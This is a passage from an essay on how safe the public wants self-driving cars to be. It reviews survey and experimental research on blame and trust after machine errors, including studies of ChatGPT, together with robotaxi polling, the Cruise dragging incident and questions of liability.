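| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 85 | 188 |
| Half of respondents would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
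| Half of respondents would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Human drivers in China killed about 90 times as many people as half the respondents said they would accept, yet people there still use the roads. A government that took these answers literally would have to ban ordinary cars before considering driverless ones. The ratio between the two groups' answers is more believable than the answers themselves, because both groups probably understated how many deaths they tolerate in practice.

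Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one. In the first of three studies, with 1,745 people, only 11 percent said they would ride in a car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. People who thought they drove well demanded safer cars, and nearly all respondents thought they drove well. The median respondent believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

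Some of this confidence could be justified. Suppose that 90 drivers each cause one crash in ten years and ten bad drivers cause ten each, making 190 crashes. If everyone drove like the 90, there would be 100, so nine in ten drivers could correctly say that crashes would fall by 47 percent if everyone drove as they do. A careful driver gives up some safety by switching to a car that is only slightly safer than an average that includes drunk drivers. But in the second study, half of the 896 people ranked themselves ahead of at least 76 percent of other drivers, which can't be true of half the drivers in a country.

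The third study, with 1,925 people, tested whether correcting this mistake would reduce how much safety people ask for. Half of them first read that most people overrate their own driving. This group ranked themselves about 12 percentage points lower than the other half did and asked for less safety from a human driver, but not measurably less from a self-driving car. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. Overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people ask for so much safety from self-driving cars.

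Distrust may be a better explanation. In a further study, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each exactly as safe as the average driver. The students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. Someone who doesn't trust the car may not believe that it is as safe as described.

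### Who gets the blame

Experiments on blame don't show a simple prejudice against machines. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described cars that had killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. In one study, a fully driverless car and its maker scored about 76 for blame, but about 60 if a human supervisor had also failed to act.

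*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people mainly blame the driver, even when they accept that automation made the driver less able to step in. This reaction would favour Tesla over Waymo, because Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to share the blame.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) came closest to testing how people judge failures that a competent person would avoid. In the study, 317 participants judged crashes in simple, unfamiliar and complex situations, with either a human or a machine driving. Averaged over both kinds of driver, blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines somewhat more than people overall, but the difference was inconclusive in simple situations.

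So people judge easy mistakes harshly whoever makes them, including a human driver who runs into a parked fire engine. If a machine's errors are mostly of this kind, people will blame it more per crash than they blame human drivers, even if they judge both by the same standard.

### Easy mistakes and trust

Besides prompting blame, a crash can change how far people trust the machine to avoid another. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied trust using school mathematics problems. They asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a problem, showed them how it had done on a different one, and let them revise the prediction. People lowered their expectations more after a failure on a problem that humans find easy than after a failure on a hard one. This misled them, because the ChatGPT version tested did no better on the easy problems than on the hard ones.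 It got 82 percent of the problems right, compared with 67 percent for people.

The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents wrong answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the answers as equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where to install the seat or, more strangely, which baby food to buy. Later, 49 percent of the parents who saw the more reasonable kind of mistake chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the stranger kind.

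In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments about how a language model's answer to one question should change expectations about its answer to another. A statistical model fitted to these judgments estimated a 46 percent chance that someone would change their mind after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. In one of their examples, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour made people more likely to doubt the language model on chemistry, while a right answer did little to reassure them. People could also be too trusting. When a mistake would have serious consequences, they were likely to use the most capable models of the time on questions those models got wrong.

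The most recent experiment did not find the expected effect, that failures on easy tasks put people off a tool more than failures on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, which paid them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But the average was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

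The two results may be compatible. In the diagram experiment, people watched ten attempts in order of difficulty and could see where the tool failed. The parents saw only a few odd answers and had to guess what else might go wrong. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people accept unhumanlike abilities when they can tell where the limits are, as they do with calculators. If that is right, a company that publishes exactly where its cars fail may lose less trust than one that publishes only an average.

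### Opinion where robotaxis operate

In polls by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, after the Uber death and a fatal Tesla crash. In early 2025, 61 percent were afraid and 13 percent said they would trust such a car, though most of those polled had never been near a robotaxi.

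Opinion has moved further in San Francisco, where people see the cars every day. Polling by GrowSF, a local political group, found about two-thirds of voters in favour of robotaxis in July 2025, up from fewer than half in 2023. The dragging happened between the two polls, so it did not permanently turn voters against robotaxis.

Experience is a likely reason for the change, but there are other possible reasons. Cruise's robotaxi service had ended by 2025 and Waymo had a better record, so voters were judging a different service. GrowSF also favours robotaxis. Comparing riders with non-riders wouldn't settle the question, since people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them. A better test would be to give randomly chosen people free rides and survey them again months later. Even that would measure only the views of passengers, and road crews and firefighters have a quite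 different experience of the cars.

### Bias or evidence

Shariff and colleagues think the public's demands are largely a bias that leads to deaths. They cite a RAND estimate that introducing driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years. Many of those lives would be lost if people refused to ride in the safer cars, or if one gruesome crash shut down a fleet that was preventing other crashes.

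The argument works only if we know how safe the cars are. The survey question states that the car is 10 percent safer. In practice, the figure usually comes from a company that wants to sell rides, and is often based on too few miles to estimate the rate of deaths. An obvious mistake can then be useful evidence of how carefully the company tested its software.

Suppose half of all new robotaxi companies test carefully and half don't. Over its first million miles, a careful company has a 20 percent chance of a crash in a difficult merge, and a careless one has a 30 percent chance. The chance of driving into something obvious is 1 percent for the careful company and 10 percent for the careless one. A merge crash raises the probability that the company is careless from 50 to 60 percent, whereas hitting something obvious raises it to 91 percent. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds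 whenever careful testing reduces easy errors by a larger proportion than hard ones.

The mathematics experiment shows how this inference can go wrong. ChatGPT's errors on easy problems meant that people couldn't use their own sense of difficulty to predict where it would fail, not that it was bad at mathematics. We assume that a person who can merge onto a busy freeway will also stop for a fire engine, but we can't assume the same of a machine. It is therefore reasonable to worry about a machine's strange failures and to take less comfort from its impressive successes.

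How much one strange failure should change our minds depends on what we already know. Cruise had published collision results for only a million driverless miles. Those results counted a collision the same way whether the car then waited for help or drove off with someone underneath, so nobody could have foreseen the dragging from the average. A little over six months before the dragging, Cruise's software had misjudged a bus after losing sight of its front half. It would have been right to take that crash as a sign that the cars might mishandle other things they had just detected.

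Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, so one more strange crash on a city street should hardly change anyone's estimate of their injury rate on such streets. That rate already includes whatever harm the hidden faults have done. We could still learn something from the crash about freeways, new software or deaths, because we have much less data on them.

So the reaction to easy errors is partly sound, particularly when a fleet is new or its owner has hidden something. But this reasoning doesn't justify demanding that a fleet be four or five times as safe as human drivers, and someone who ignores hundreds of millions of miles of good data because of one video is making a mistake that may lead to more deaths.

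### What surveys can tell lawmakers

Surveys can reveal concerns that a crash rate leaves out. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked Germans to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles, knowing that any collision would kill everyone involved. Driving in the middle made a collision least likely, but people tended to move the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even when they imagined themselves inside it and the move raised their own risk. They also gave cyclists slightly more room.

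The sample was initially representative, but the analysis included only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly. Their views may differ from those of the public as a whole. A majority's willingness to move risk onto a person driving alone also does not show that doing so is fair to that person.

The acceptance surveys also don't measure whether a car's risks are fair to people outside it. Shariff and colleagues asked whether people would ride. Someone who thinks the car is too dangerous can take another taxi, but a pedestrian can't decline to share the street with it. A car could therefore attract millions of passengers and still impose an unfair risk on people outside it, or be fair to everyone and attract no passengers. This makes willingness to ride the wrong basis for a legal minimum.

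In a product liability case, an American court could treat a good survey as evidence of what ordinary consumers expect of a car near a fire engine. The European test is what safety the public is entitled to expect, which no survey can measure. That entitlement would have been the same even if Cruise's advertising had persuaded everyone that its cars were nearly perfect, or its crash had persuaded everyone that they were dangerous.

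A poll also cannot make a decision legitimate if people answered without the relevant facts. In August 2023, state regulators let Cruise expand its service over the objections of San Francisco officials, who had complained for months about robotaxis obstructing fire crews. A survey that October could have measured residents' opinions of Cruise, but until the DMV's order most of them could not have known that a Cruise car had dragged a woman along the street.
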